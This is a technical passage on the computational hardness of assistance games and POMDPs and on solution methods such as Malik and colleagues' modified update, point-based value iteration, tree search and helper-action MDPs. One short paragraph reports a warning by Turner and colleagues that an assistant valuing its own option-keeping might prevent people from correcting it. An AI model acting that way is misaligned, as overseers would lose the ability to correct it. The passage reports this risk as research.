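An assistant that always sets y to the opposite of x earns 1 whatever the goal, so the best expected reward is 1 and the formula is true. If the second clause is changed to "x or not y", both clauses are true when x is 1. But when x is 0, one clause is true only if y = 1 and the other only if y = 0, so the assistant satisfies the human's goal only half the time. The best expected reward is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the formula is false.

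The order of the variables matters too. If the assistant had to set y before the human set x, it would earn only 0.75 on the original formula as well, because for either value of y, one value of x would make one clause false. In a long formula, the assistant has to choose each value with all the human's later choices in mind. With 20 "for every" variables, the human has 1,048,576 possible sequences of choices.

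The assistant can see whether the hidden clause is true yet, but this never helps. Once the clause is true, there is nothing left to do, and until then the assistant has to allow for every clause that is still false. An expected reward of 1 is therefore possible exactly when the formula is true, so an algorithm that could always find the best assistant could also decide every such formula.

The problem is no easier when the world is deterministic, because the human's behaviour still supplies randomness. Fern and colleagues note that ordinary POMDPs, by contrast, drop from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete when their dynamics are deterministic. Even the helper-action MDPs they study, a restricted model in which unwanted help does no harm, are PSPACE-complete in general.

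This proof is only about exact solutions, though. A false formula may fail for only one clause and one sequence of human choices. With 10 clauses and 20 "for every" variables, that lowers the expected reward by as little as one part in ten million. Nobody using the assistant would notice the difference, so on its own the proof doesn't show that a nearly optimal assistant is hard to find.

### The full game with a human who optimises

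Fern and colleagues fix the human's behaviour. When the human also chooses her best strategy, the assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, so it is no harder than NEXP. Restrictions can lower that complexity. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified kinds of decentralised problem whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the increase from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief, which the coordinator construction gives an assistance game.

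Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the complexity of the reduced problem as exponentially lower than the NEXP-hard bound. More exactly, the full game is PSPACE-complete if its description lists every goal and the horizon is polynomial. The argument for this has two parts and is derived here, not taken from the literature.

The upper limit is polynomial memory, which is enough to solve the coordinator's problem. There are exponentially many decision rules, but each one is a table with only one entry per goal. A program can try the rules one at a time, pairing each with every assistant action. For each human action and next state that could follow, it evaluates the rest of the game in the same way before going on to the next. At any moment it stores only one state, one belief, one rule and a few running totals for each step of the current branch. With ten goals and 20 steps, the stored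 rules take up 200 entries. The probabilities gain digits as the program multiplies them along a branch, but the number of digits also stays polynomial.

Fern and colleagues' proof needs two changes to show that the game is also as hard as anything in PSPACE, because an optimising human could signal her clause through her choices of 0 and 1, and transitions in the full game can't depend on θ. First, chance sets the "for every" variables instead of the human. Second, after each variable receives a value, the human reports whether that value makes her clause true, and the world state records whether she has ever reported "yes". A false report carries a penalty of 2m × 2ᵏ, where m is the number of clauses and k is the number of variables set by chance. Any situation that can arise has a probability of at least 1/(m × 2ᵏ), so the expected penalty if she ever lies is at least 2. Lying could gain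 her at most 1, so she tells the truth. Her reports then reveal only what the assistant could already see in the original proof, and the pair can earn 1 exactly when the formula is true.

The assistance POMDP, in which the human's policy is fixed, and the full game are therefore in the same complexity class. In practice, the full game is much harder to solve because the coordinator has many more actions to choose from, but complexity classes are too coarse to reflect this difference.

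The condition that the description lists every goal and state also matters. Designers often describe a world by its features instead, and 20 yes-or-no features are enough to specify 1,048,576 states. Lusena and colleagues prove that with such compact descriptions, approximating even a fully visible MDP within a fixed margin is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. That class is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this, even when the planner knows the human's goal exactly.

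### Which conclusions are certain

Some of these conclusions are theorems without conditions, while others would fail if certain complexity classes turned out to be equal.

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm solves every finite-horizon POMDP, hidden-goal MDP or assistance game | P ≠ PSPACE |
| No polynomial-time algorithm estimates the value of every finite-horizon POMDP within a fixed fraction | P ≠ PSPACE |
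| No polynomial-time algorithm always finds an above-average policy for an agent without memory | P ≠ NP |
| No polynomial-time algorithm solves every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP | Nothing unproved |
| No algorithm decides every infinite-horizon POMDP question | Nothing unproved |

Assuming that P ≠ PSPACE is safer than assuming that P ≠ NP. NP is contained in PSPACE, so P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE, but P = NP would not settle whether P = PSPACE.

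Both questions were still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled several related ones that year. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96% confident of it. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a central NP-complete problem takes exponential time, then raised it to 96% when the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The refutation does not change any entry in the table, because none depends on that hypothesis, but NP-completeness is no longer a reason to expect fully exponential running times.

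### How much the worst case matters

A worst-case theorem shows only that no fast algorithm succeeds on every instance. Lusena and colleagues stress that many POMDPs have fast methods that come close to the best value, but that no fast method is guaranteed to do so for all of them. Fortnow writes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely meet an NP-complete problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for planning with hidden goals, which is in a harder complexity class.

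Fern and colleagues call their own hard instances "quite pathological". In these instances the human acts at random, so the assistant can learn almost nothing about her goal from her behaviour until it is too late to use the information. Ordinary behaviour is more informative, because a person who wants tea usually does something that a person who wants coffee wouldn't.

In the hard instances, the assistant also has no way to ask about the goal. Suppose that in the false formula above it could give up 0.1 of reward to learn the human's clause. It would ask only when x is 0, and its expected reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.95. More generally, suppose one question reduces the reward by c, takes no time and always gets a truthful and complete answer. An assistant that asks at the start then faces an ordinary MDP, which it can solve in polynomial time. No assistant can do better than one that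 knows the goal from the beginning, so asking at the start falls short of the optimum by at most c. The optimal assistant might avoid the question by planning around its ignorance, but finding such a plan is computationally hard.

The difficulty also depends on the number of goals. Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko on POMDPs in which each observation is compatible with at most q hidden states. For any fixed q, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within a fixed margin of the best policy if the reward is the probability of reaching a target. In an assistance POMDP, q is the number of goals, since the assistant sees everything except θ. The result doesn't cover the hard formulas because larger formulas have more clauses, and therefore more goals. A kitchen assistant choosing between tea and coffee has only two goals to consider, but an assistant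 that has to allow for any combination of 30 yes-or-no preferences has more than a billion.

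## How can the exact solution be computed exponentially faster?

The hardness theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast on every assistance game, but existing algorithms can still be made faster. In the coordinator's problem, most of the computation goes into listing decision rules, nearly all of which are poor. In 2018, Malik and colleagues showed that a planner can find the best decision rule without listing the others. Their method changes one line of value iteration, the standard exact algorithm for POMDPs.

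### Plans and α-vectors

Value iteration works with conditional plans σ = (a, v), where a is the action to take now and v is a table that gives a further plan for each possible observation. One conditional plan for the hot-drinks assistant is "ask, then serve whichever drink the person names."

A plan's value depends on the hidden state, so the planner stores one value for each hidden state in a list called the plan's α-vector. In the tea example, the first number is the plan's value if the person wants tea, and the second is its value if they want coffee. Serving tea has the vector (10, 0), serving coffee has (0, 10), and asking before serving has (9, 9).

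The planner computes a plan's value at a given belief by averaging the entries of the plan's vector, weighted by the belief. If tea has probability 0.75, the three plans are worth 7.5, 2.5 and 9. The assistant should serve tea when its probability is above 0.9, serve coffee when it is below 0.1, and ask in between. Three vectors are therefore enough to choose a plan at any of the infinitely many beliefs. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, credit Sondik with the 1971 proof that a finite set of vectors is enough for any finite horizon.

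The planner computes each vector from the vectors of the plans that may follow:

α_σ(x) = R(x) + γ Σ_{x′, z} P(x′, z | x, a) α_{v(z)}(x′).

The reward depends only on the state, as in Malik and colleagues' version. The algorithm starts with plans for the last step and works backwards. At each step it combines every action with every way of assigning a continuation plan to each observation, computes the vectors, and prunes those that are not needed at any belief. From n continuation plans it builds |A| · n^|Z| new ones, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of observations.

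### Taking the decision rules out of the action set

Malik and colleagues plan for the assistant alone instead of for the coordinator. A plan is then σ = (a^A, v), where a^A is the assistant's current action and v gives the plan the assistant follows after each possible human action.

The planner works backwards, so it already has the vectors of the continuation plans when it evaluates σ. It can therefore work out what each human action would lead to if her goal were θ:

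Q(s, θ, a^H, σ) = Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a^H, a^A) α_{v(a^H)}(s′, θ).

The human knows θ and the assistant's plan, so she chooses the action with the largest Q. Putting that choice into the backup gives the modified Bellman update:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max_{a^H} Q(s, θ, a^H, σ).

If the reward also depends on the actions, it moves inside the maximum.

Dropping the other decision rules does not make the solution worse. Once the assistant's plan is fixed, the vector's entry for a goal depends only on the action the rule gives for that goal. For example, what the human would do if she wanted soup does not affect the value when she wants a sandwich. The planner can therefore choose the best action for each goal separately. The resulting vector is at least as large as any other rule's vector in every entry, so no other rule is better under any belief. Malik and colleagues prove in their first theorem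 that value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy.

The update also accounts for the human changing her behaviour whenever the assistant changes its plan. The planner computes her best actions afresh for each plan, so it doesn't need a single model of her behaviour.

### One backup with two recipes

In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, a sandwich needs one meat and two bread, and soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. At each step, each player adds one ingredient or nothing. Suppose the counter is empty, two steps remain, and the players earn a reward of 1 if they finish with exactly the right ingredients. The discount factor is 0.95.

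Consider the plan "make meat now, then make tomatoes if the human made bread, and bread otherwise". After the first step, the values are:

| Human's first action | Assistant's next action | Q if she wants a sandwich | Q if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Tomatoes | 0 | 0.95 |
| Tomatoes | Bread | 0 | 0.95 |
| Meat | Bread | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Bread | 0.95 | 0 |

In the first row, the counter holds meat and bread, and the assistant is about to add tomatoes. A human who wants soup also adds tomatoes, which completes the soup and earns a reward of 1 on the next step. A human who wants a sandwich can no longer get one.

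The largest value in each Q column is 0.95. Discounting by one more step gives the plan's vector, (0.9025, 0.9025), so this plan always produces the right meal. It requires the human to do nothing at first if she wants a sandwich. Doing so would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here bread would lead the assistant to add tomatoes. Malik and colleagues found the same kind of waiting in an optimal solution.

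The standard update would compute a separate vector for each of the 16 decision rules that could go with this plan. Two of those rules give (0.9025, 0.9025), and the other 14 are worse for at least one recipe and better for neither. The modified update needs only the eight Q values in the table. With ten recipes it would need 40, while the standard update would compute vectors for 1,048,576 rules.

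### A human who makes mistakes

The maximum assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Malik and colleagues also give a version in which she chooses each action with a probability π^H that depends on its Q value:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ Σ_{a^H} π^H(a^H | Q) · Q(s, θ, a^H, σ).

For a Boltzmann-rational human, π^H is proportional to exp(βQ). A larger β means fewer mistakes here but more mistakes in the off-switch formula, which divides by β. With β = 5 at both steps, the plan above has a value of about 0.86 if she wants a sandwich and 0.88 if she wants soup. The value is higher for soup because two of her first actions lead to it.

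The proof of optimality relies on the maximum, so it doesn't extend to the noisy version if the planner prunes in the usual way. Suppose β is 1, the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0. The human almost never chooses the wrong action, and the average is 9.9995. If the assistant responds more helpfully to the wrong action, so that it is worth 5, she chooses it more often and the average falls to 9.967. The less helpful response can therefore be part of the better plan, but a planner that discards every continuation with lower values throughout would have discarded it. The loss in this example is tiny, but it shows that the noisy version lacks the rational version's guarantee.

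### What the update saves and what stays expensive

Malik and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the modified update reduces the time and memory for a single step of value iteration by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|, which is exponential in the number of goals. Time and memory are both proportional to the number of actions, which falls from |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^A| to |A^A|.

The number of plans still grows with the horizon under the theorem. The human's actions are the assistant's observations, so n continuation plans produce |A^A| · n^|A^H| new ones. In the cooking game with three ingredients, the assistant has 4 plans for the last step, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 for the last two steps, and about 4.4 trillion for the last three if the planner prunes nothing. Pineau and colleagues note that the time can be doubly exponential in the horizon in the worst case, but that with good pruning the number of vectors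 often seems to grow only singly exponentially. Pruning is also slow, because checking a single vector can require solving a linear program with one variable per state.

The vectors also have an entry for every combination of world state and goal. With the modified update, each additional goal adds much less computation, but the planner still needs a list of the possible goals.

### Planning for a sample of beliefs

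Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau and colleagues developed, avoids the growth in plans by planning only for a chosen set of beliefs B. In an ordinary POMDP it works as follows:

1. For each belief in B and each action, find the best continuation vector after each observation, and add up the results.
2. Keep the vector of the best action at that belief and discard the rest. The planner never stores more than one vector per belief.
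3. After a round of backups, simulate one step forward from the beliefs in B, add new beliefs that are far from the existing ones, and repeat.

The planner can stop after any round and use the plan it has. Malik and colleagues adapt the method by computing the human's action probabilities from her Q values during the backup. They prove that the error in the value function is at most

(R_max − R_min) · ε_B / (1 − γ)²,

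where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and ε_B is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in B. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

The bound holds because a plan's value changes linearly with the belief. Suppose B contains b but not a nearby belief b′, so the planner uses the best plan for b at both. The best plan for b′ can't be better at b, so its advantage at b′ is at most the distance between the two beliefs times the largest possible difference between two plans' values, which is (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ). Each backup can add an error of this size, and summing the discounted errors gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

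The guarantee is numerically weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 400 × ε_B, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires an ε_B of 0.00025. With two goals, that takes about 4,000 evenly spaced beliefs for each world state if every belief is reachable, and the number grows exponentially with the number of goals. Pineau and colleagues got good results with far fewer beliefs, sometimes fewer than the problem had states.

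The bound also covers only the error from leaving beliefs out, and in an assistance game even a backup at one belief can be hard to compute. The human's choice depends on all the assistant's possible responses, so the planner has to choose those responses together, whereas a planner for an ordinary POMDP can choose its response to each observation separately. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, even in a game with one human move and one reply, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint reward unless RP = NP, that is, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems. A fast method for performing every such backup exactly would exceed that 63%, so none exists unless RP = NP.

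### Searching by simulation

PBVI still computes with every state. Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* introduced POMCP, which samples possible futures instead. POMCP needs only a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward, and Silver and Veness applied it to a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

The algorithm builds a tree of histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. Each simulation starts from a hidden state drawn from the current belief. Inside the tree, the planner chooses the action a that maximises

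V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha)),

where V(ha) is the average reward so far after taking a in history h, N counts visits, and c sets how much the planner explores. The second term is large for actions that it has rarely tried. When a simulation leaves the tree, the planner acts at random to the end, adds one new history to the tree, and updates the averages along the path.

POMCP handles large numbers of states well but large numbers of actions badly, because every action adds a branch at every history. It is therefore poorly suited to the coordinator's problem. In Malik and colleagues' adaptation, the planner branches only on the assistant's actions. Each simulation draws a goal θ, and at each history the planner keeps a running estimate of each human action's value under each goal. It chooses the simulated human's action using the estimates for the drawn θ, plus the same kind of bonus for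 rarely tried actions.

Malik and colleagues' fourth theorem states that, with suitable exploration, the estimated values converge to the optimal ones, with a bias of order log(N)/N after N visits. Their proof assumes that the estimates for the human converge to her true values, after which the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. But her true values depend on how the assistant interprets her, and two simulated players who learn together can settle on a bad convention, such as "milk means coffee" in the kitchen game. The proof doesn't rule this out. Occasional exploration doesn't correct the convention, because neither player gains by changing alone. Exact value iteration avoids this problem because it compares complete plans.

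Even for an ordinary POMDP, the original convergence result holds only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) replaces the logarithmic exploration bonus with a polynomial one and derives bounds that hold after any finite number of simulations. In these bounds, the error shrinks no faster than the inverse square root of the number of simulations, so guaranteeing a tenth of the error takes at least a hundred times as many simulations. The analysis assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't cover a search in which the simulated human's behaviour changes as the estimates improve.

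### The cooking experiments

Malik and colleagues tested all three methods on the cooking game. The assistant starts with every recipe equally likely, and the pair earn 1 for the right meal and nothing otherwise. With two ingredients, exact value iteration took the following times:

| Number of recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.111 seconds |
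| 4 | Out of memory | 0.158 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.219 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.307 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,550 times faster, although the theorem guarantees a factor of only 3³ = 27 for a single step, since each player has three actions. The measured speedup is probably larger because surplus plans from one step multiply in the next, and the planner also spends time pruning them.

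Extra ingredients slowed both versions much more than extra recipes did. This fits the formula for the number of plans, which has the number of human actions in the exponent. With three ingredients, the standard update did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

Malik and colleagues allowed the standard and adapted versions of the point-based method an hour of computation. Both reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with three and four ingredients. With five, the standard version got 0, while the adapted version still reached the maximum with up to seven. In a test with four recipes, the adapted version reached 0.679 and the standard one 0.451, so an hour wasn't always enough even for the adapted version.

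Each tree search used 30,000 samples. With four recipes and four ingredients, the adapted search reached an average value of 0.631, compared with 0.429 for standard POMCP and 0.511 for FV-POMCP, a search method designed for teams whose members can see each other's actions. The results varied a lot, with reported margins of 0.12 to 0.22, so this comparison is less decisive than the timings. The gap was clearer in larger games, and with six or seven ingredients only the adapted search solved the problem.

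A second test simulated a Mars rover that a scientist steers for part of the day and that acts alone for the rest. Only the scientist knows how much each type of rock is worth. When the rover could take more than one step at a time, the two other searches ran out of memory almost immediately. The adapted search took less than two hours to solve the game with two steps for each player.

These experiments are good evidence that listing decision rules was the main obstacle in small games, but weaker evidence about practical assistants. One of the cooking games had about 10¹⁰ states, but the exact timings stop at six recipes, and a meal takes only a few steps. Malik and colleagues say the method is far from handling the high-dimensional, continuous real world.

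### What researchers have built on it

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) obtains the same kind of saving for teams of any size, provided each player knows everything the player below knows. An assistance game is the two-player case, with the human above the assistant. The planner chooses actions for one player at a time, starting at the bottom. For each higher player, it chooses a separate action for each thing that player might know, as the modified update chooses a separate human action for each θ. This avoids searching through a doubly exponential number of joint decision rules and still finds an optimal solution.

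The saving depends on the players wanting the same thing. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies a game in which only one player has full information and the players have opposed interests, and finds that the solution methods for assistance games don't apply. The modified update can use a maximum because the human wants the assistant's plan to succeed. An opponent would want it to fail and might gain by hiding what she knows, so the planner would have to solve a small competitive game at every step.

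*AssistanceZero* applies tree search to a much larger assistance game but fixes the human's policy in advance. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build on the analysis of teaching and interpretation in the exact solution, but they consider planning over beliefs too slow for an assistant to do while working with someone, even with the exponential saving.

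## Which assistance games can be solved quickly with a guarantee?

Another way to gain speed is to restrict the game until a fast method provably comes close to the best result. Researchers have done this for games where the human can ignore bad help, where she announces her objective at a time the assistant can't influence, or where each round is a single exchange. Others have found fast methods for POMDPs with informative observations, but it is unclear whether these results cover an assistant that learns from human actions. All these guarantees concern total reward rather than deference.

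### Help that the human can ignore

Fern and colleagues designed the helper-action MDP to leave out what makes their general model hard to solve. Each human action has a matching helper action that the assistant can offer, such as opening a door or providing a shortcut to a folder. The assistant makes one offer, and then the human acts. If the offer matches an action she considers good for her goal, she takes that action and the pair receive a bonus of 1. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway, and there is no penalty for the offer.

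An assistant that knew her goal would earn the bonus at every step, so the regret of an assistant without that knowledge is the number of offers she turns down. Fern and colleagues call these mispredictions.

They analyse a simple rule in which the assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the human has done. For each action, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which that action would be good, and offers the action with the largest total. The rule is myopic, meaning that it scores only the next offer and leaves out the value of what the assistant might learn from the reply.

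Suppose the human turns down an offer and does something else. There are two possibilities:

- The goals that favour the offered action held at least half of the probability left on the list. She would have accepted under any of them, so the assistant can cross them all off.
- Those goals held less than half. The goals that favour what she actually did then held less than half too, because the assistant had offered the action with the largest total. Only these goals can stay on the list.

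Either way, every misprediction removes at least half of the remaining probability. After n mispredictions, the list holds at most 2⁻ⁿ of the prior. The true goal g never leaves the list, so its prior probability P(g) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which means that n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over goals gives

expected mispredictions ≤ Σ_g P(g) log₂(1/P(g)) = H(P),

where H(P) is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

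With 1,024 equally likely folders, the entropy is 10 bits, so the human turns down at most ten offers whether she takes 20 steps or 2,000. If she wants one particular folder half the time and the other 1,023 share the remaining probability equally, the expected number of offers she turns down is at most six.

No assistant can do much better than the upper bound in every case. Suppose each folder contains two subfolders, down through ten levels, and the user is equally likely to want any of the 1,024 folders at the bottom. Any assistant has an even chance of guessing the right branch at each level, so it makes five mispredictions on average. Fern and colleagues leave open whether the factor-of-two gap between this example and the upper bound can be closed.

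The rule also tolerates a wrong prior. If the assistant plans with P′ when the true distribution is P, the expected number of mispredictions is at most

H(P) + KL(P ‖ P′), where KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ_g P(g) log₂(P(g)/P′(g)).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. For the human with one favourite folder, an assistant that treats all 1,024 folders as equally likely has a bound of 6 + 4 = 10. Knowing her habits can lower this bound by up to four mispredictions. An overconfident prior is riskier than a vague one. If P′ gives the right folder a probability of one in a million, the bound for that folder is about 20, and if P′ gives it zero, there is no bound.

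The proof depends on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that a rejected offer leaves the world unchanged, so mistakes don't compound. A small fixed penalty c for each rejected offer, such as the time she takes to read it, would only multiply the bound by 1 + c, but an offer that sent her down the wrong corridor could set her back much more. The second is that she accepts every offer that suits her goal. This makes a rejection conclusive, so a single careless one could permanently remove the true goal from the list. A Boltzmann-rational human might make any choice under any goal, so the assistant could never rule a goal out and the halving argument would fail.

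The guarantee is for a nearly optimal assistant. Finding the exact optimum is still PSPACE-complete in general, but it gets easier if the human or the world is more predictable:

| Human | World | Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of good actions | Random | Highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| One good action per state and goal | Random or deterministic | Highest expected reward | The myopic rule is optimal |
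| One good action per state and goal | Deterministic | Fewest mispredictions in the worst case | In P |
| At most k good actions, for a constant k such as 2 | Deterministic | Fewest mispredictions in the worst case | NP-complete |

When only one action is good, the human's next move doesn't depend on the offer. The assistant then learns the same amount from every offer, so it loses nothing by ignoring information when it chooses one. When two actions are good, the offer can influence which one she takes, and the assistant could use this to learn more about her goal.

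In the polynomial-time case, the number of mispredictions depends on how the human's paths to the goals branch. The planner builds a tree of these paths and gives every leaf a rank of 0. Each branching point gets the highest rank among its branches, plus one if two or more tie for the highest. The rank at the root is the smallest possible number of mispredictions in the worst case. The nest of folders ten levels deep has rank 10, but a flat list of 1,024 folders has rank 1, because the human's first choice reveals her goal.

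### An objective that arrives later

In a helper-action MDP, the human's behaviour gradually reveals her goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a game in which the assistant can learn nothing about the reward function until the human announces all of it. They call this a delayed-specification game. The announcement comes at a random time that doesn't depend on anything the assistant does. One of their examples is a restaurant that prepares before its customers arrive, without knowing what they will order.

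After the announcement, the assistant faces an ordinary MDP, so the only open question is what it should do while it waits. Suppose the announcement comes at each step with probability p. Let R̄(s) = E[R(s)] be the average reward of state s under the prior. Let V̄(s) = E[V*(s)] be the best total reward the assistant could get from s if it knew the reward function, averaged over the possible reward functions.

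The chance that the assistant is still waiting at step i is (1 − p)ⁱ, and in that case it collects R̄(sᵢ) on average. The chance that the announcement comes exactly at step i is (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹p, and the assistant can then expect V̄(sᵢ) from there on. Its choices affect the states from step 1 onwards, and the expected total from those steps is

Σᵢ γⁱ [(1 − p)ⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ p V̄(sᵢ)].

Taking out a factor of 1/(1 − p), which doesn't affect which policy is best, leaves

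Σᵢ ((1 − p)γ)ⁱ [(1 − p) R̄(sᵢ) + p V̄(sᵢ)].

This is the total reward in an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)].

The assistant can therefore solve one MDP for each possible goal, average their values, and solve one more MDP with the reward R′. With ten goals, that makes eleven MDPs, each solvable in polynomial time.

For example, suppose an assistant can set a drinks machine permanently to tea or coffee, or leave it unset. The machine earns 1 at each step if it is set to the drink the human wants, and 0 otherwise. The human wants tea with probability 0.6, and γ is 0.9. For a machine set to tea, R̄ is 0.6 and V̄ is 6, so R′ is 0.6 + 5.4p. For an unset machine, R̄ is 0 and V̄ is 9, because the assistant can make the right choice one step after the announcement, so R′ is 9p. Waiting is better when p is above 1/6, which means the assistant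 expects the announcement within six steps. If it expects a longer wait, it should set the machine to tea.

The calculation is easy because the assistant can't affect what it learns or when. Whatever it does, its belief stays at the prior until the announcement and then becomes certain, so the planner never has to compare actions by what they might reveal. The term E[V*(s)] rewards the assistant for keeping its options open, which can look like caution about the human's wishes, but it gives the assistant no reason to ask her anything.

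It also doesn't follow that the assistant would let her correct it. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant that shares an environment with people and values its own ability to pursue many objectives may stop them from correcting it. This cannot happen in the game, where by assumption nothing the assistant does can delay or prevent the announcement.

Turner and colleagues used the game to score an existing method for avoiding side effects, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of random objectives. They announced the true objective at step 10 of 20 and compared the penalised agent with an ordinary one on 1,000 random objectives. In a small grid world where the ordinary agent irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner, the penalised agent did better on 780 objectives. In another, where the risk was bumping into a pedestrian, it did better on 493, and Turner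 and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The experiment neither supports nor weakens the reduction to an MDP, because it tests the side-effect method, which they have not shown to be a solution of the game.

### One exchange per round

Neither of these models lets the human consider how the assistant will interpret her actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let her do so but shorten the game's horizon. In each of T rounds, the human sees a preference θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and replies, and both receive a reward. Each round uses a new preference from a sequence fixed in advance. What the assistant learns about θ is of no use after the round ends, so it never has to plan several steps ahead. Over many rounds, however, it can learn how to reply to each human action.

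It learns this from the reward it sees after every round. The assistant in the original game never sees its reward, so the results for repeated rounds don't apply to that game.

The two players' strategies can be combined in a huge number of ways. With ten preferences and four actions for each player, there are 4¹⁰ × 4⁴, or about 268 million, joint policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first reduce the problem to choosing the assistant's reply table, which lists one reply for each human action. Given the table, the best human strategy is simply to take, for each θ, the action whose entry gives the highest reward. A table S is therefore worth

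V_θ(S) = max r(a^H, a^A; θ) over the pairs (a^H, a^A) in S.

There are still |A^A|^|A^H| tables, which is over a trillion when the human has 20 actions and the assistant has four. But V_θ is monotone, meaning that adding an entry never lowers the value, and submodular, meaning that an entry helps less the more entries there already are. If one entry already gets the human her tea, another that also serves tea adds nothing. Good approximation methods exist for such functions.

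The algorithm first finds the best fractional table, in which each human action has a mixture of replies. This is a concave maximization problem, which is easy to solve. The algorithm then rounds the fractions at random to get an ordinary table, and this step loses some reward. Suppose k entries each have a 1/k chance of ending up with the one reply that suits a certain preference. If the draws are independent, the probability that no entry gets that reply is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. The algorithm's rounding does at least this well, so it keeps at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the fractional table's value.

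The players still have to coordinate without a central planner. The human sees every θ, so she can run the central algorithm herself and play her half of its solution. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and updates it with the rewards. Each time the human switches to a new solution, the assistant must learn new replies, so the algorithm limits her to roughly √T switches. With m switches, the assistant loses about √(Tm) in total, which gives the T^(3/4) rate when m = √T.

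If the players agree on a code in advance, each switch takes far fewer rounds. The human announces a switch with a secret string of actions and then spells out the new reply table. With four actions for each player and 10,000 rounds, the string takes 14 rounds and the table takes four. These 18 rounds replace a long period of trial and error at each switch, so total regret grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No pair of algorithms can improve on √T in general.

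The target, 63% of the best fixed joint policy's reward, is modest. If the human is equally likely to want tea or coffee and the right drink is worth 10, the target is 6.3 per round, while an assistant that always serves tea earns 5 on average. The theorem also requires the human to run an optimisation algorithm, so it applies only to pairs in which both players follow a program.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP. The proof starts from the maximum coverage problem, which asks for the k sets in a given collection that together contain the most elements. Suppose the assistant can pack any one of 50 bags, each suited to some of the trips the human might take. She can tell it about her trip only by pressing one of k buttons. A reply table assigns a bag to each button, and the pair succeed if at least one of the k chosen bags suits the trip. The best table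 therefore uses the k bags that between them suit the most trips. With three buttons, a program can check all 19,600 choices of bags, but with 20 buttons there are about 47 trillion.

Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some k sets together contain everything from the case where every choice of k sets misses more than about 37%. A learning algorithm that guaranteed more than 63% could tell these cases apart. Given random trips, it would find a table that suits noticeably more than 63% of them in the first case, where some table suits them all, and could never find one in the second. The conclusion involves RP rather than P because the learning algorithm may use randomness.

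These games are hard because the human has too few signals. If there were a button for every trip, the human could press the one for their trip and the assistant would pack the best bag for it.

The guarantee also depends on the sequence of preferences being fixed in advance. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved so far, there are games in which every learning algorithm fails. With three preferences and two human actions, the players can lose at least T/6 over T rounds compared with the best fixed policy, an average of at least 1/6 per round however long they play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of long interactions with a single fixed preference, as in the original assistance game.

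### Are human actions informative enough?

For longer interactions, planning may stay manageable if the human's actions reveal enough about her goal. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved a result of this kind for POMDPs in general. They measure how informative observations are by a number γ, written here as γ_obs to distinguish it from the discount factor. If two beliefs about the hidden state are a distance d apart, the distributions of the next observation under those beliefs must be at least γ_obs · d apart. Distance is again the sum of absolute differences, and the condition must hold at every step.

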